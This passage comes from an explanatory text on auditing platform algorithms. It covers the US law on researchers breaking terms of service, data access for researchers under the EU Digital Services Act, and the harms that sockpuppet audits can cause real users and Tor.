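A case brought by researchers settled more for auditors. Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to create fictitious job seekers and job advertisements to test hiring websites for discrimination. The websites' terms forbade false information, and the researchers feared that breaking them might count as accessing a computer "without authorization", a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Christian Sandvig, first author on *Auditing Algorithms*, was also an original plaintiff.

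In March 2020 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held in *Sandvig v. Barr* that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The court reasoned that terms of service are long, change often and give people poor notice of what could send them to prison. It also objected that treating violations as crimes would let website owners write their own criminal law. Because the court settled the case by interpreting the Act, it did not need to decide whether the First Amendment protects audit research that breaks these terms.

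The court noted that breaking the terms may still have consequences under civil law, and it did not decide what happens once a website has told a particular researcher to stop. ACLU of D.C.'s *Sandvig v. Barr*, an account by the organisation that represented the researchers, adds that the decision was one judge's opinion and did not stop the government from prosecuting. The researchers appealed for that reason, but dropped the appeal after the Supreme Court read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). The ACLU regards *Van Buren* as confirming its victory, though the Supreme Court left open in a footnote whether contractual limits can ever matter or only technical barriers count. An auditor in the United States can be fairly confident that breaking terms of service alone is not a federal crime, but much less confident that the platform can't sue her or close her accounts.

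### Data access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to request the data instead, both for research on systemic risks in the EU.

The first route covers data that the public can't see, such as records of what a platform recommended to whom. It has been open since 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. A researcher applies to a national regulator and must show that she belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and will publish her results free of charge. If the regulator in the platform's home country (Ireland for Google, TikTok, Meta and X) approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it lacks the data or that access would endanger security or trade secrets, and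 must propose an alternative if it does.

The second route covers data already public on the platform and requires no regulator's approval. Non-profit groups can use it too. Platforms have been slow to comply. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, including its failure to give researchers access to public data. X's terms had forbidden eligible researchers from scraping that data themselves.

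The first route could be far better than sockpuppets for estimating a population average. If a researcher obtained a random sample of users' feeds with the content labels removed but the item identifiers intact, she could label the items herself and estimate directly what users see. She wouldn't have to invent personas or guess what share of users each one represents. She could not do this for a platform's American users, or quickly enough to follow an election that has just been called. She also couldn't change one attribute of a user and observe the effect, unless the platform ran the experiment for her.

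Platform data also comes from a single source that the platform controls, so the argument about fairwashing applies to it too. Outside sampling can check it. An auditor could run a few dozen sockpuppets, save every item they receive, and include those accounts in her data request. If the platform's records omit items she saved, she has found a fault in the data before relying on it for millions of other users. KInIT found that TikTok's records lacked most of the likes and follows from KInIT's own accounts, which shows that such a comparison can be informative even when nobody is hiding anything.

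### Effects on other people

A legal audit can still do harm. A sockpuppet's likes and follows add to the counts that real users see, and may lead the platform to recommend a video to more of them. This hardly matters for a video with a million views, but eight likes would nearly double the count of an anti-vaccine video that had ten. Yan and Wu avoided using likes and follows for this reason. Auditors who need such actions can restrict them to videos that are already popular, and undo them afterwards. Auditors should also avoid clicking on advertisements, since the advertiser may have to pay.

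Fake profiles and job advertisements can waste real people's time. Wilson and Mislove planned to state in every one that the job or job seeker was not real. This protects applicants, but it also identifies the audit accounts to the platform, which may then find it easier to deceive the auditors.

An audit adds little load to a large search engine. Novaknown cites a figure of about 13.7 billion Google searches a day, so even 100,000 audit queries in one day would be fewer than one in 100,000. The load may be noticeable on a small search engine or on Tor, which depends on volunteers to run its relays. At the traffic levels measured in 2018, 10,000 queries in a day would add only about 0.4% to Tor's visits to Google. But if the auditor sent them all through five typical exit relays in one country, each relay would carry about a third more visits to Google.

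Automated queries sent through Tor use up bandwidth, but the greater harm is that they make Google more likely to block the relay's address, which would also affect people who use Tor to escape surveillance or censorship. An auditor should therefore use Tor only if her question requires it, send few queries, and stop if Google starts refusing queries from a relay. The Tor Research Safety Board, a group of researchers, reviews plans for such studies on request. If an auditor rents home connections instead, the owners may not know that a company is selling access to their connections. She should first find out how the company obtained their consent.
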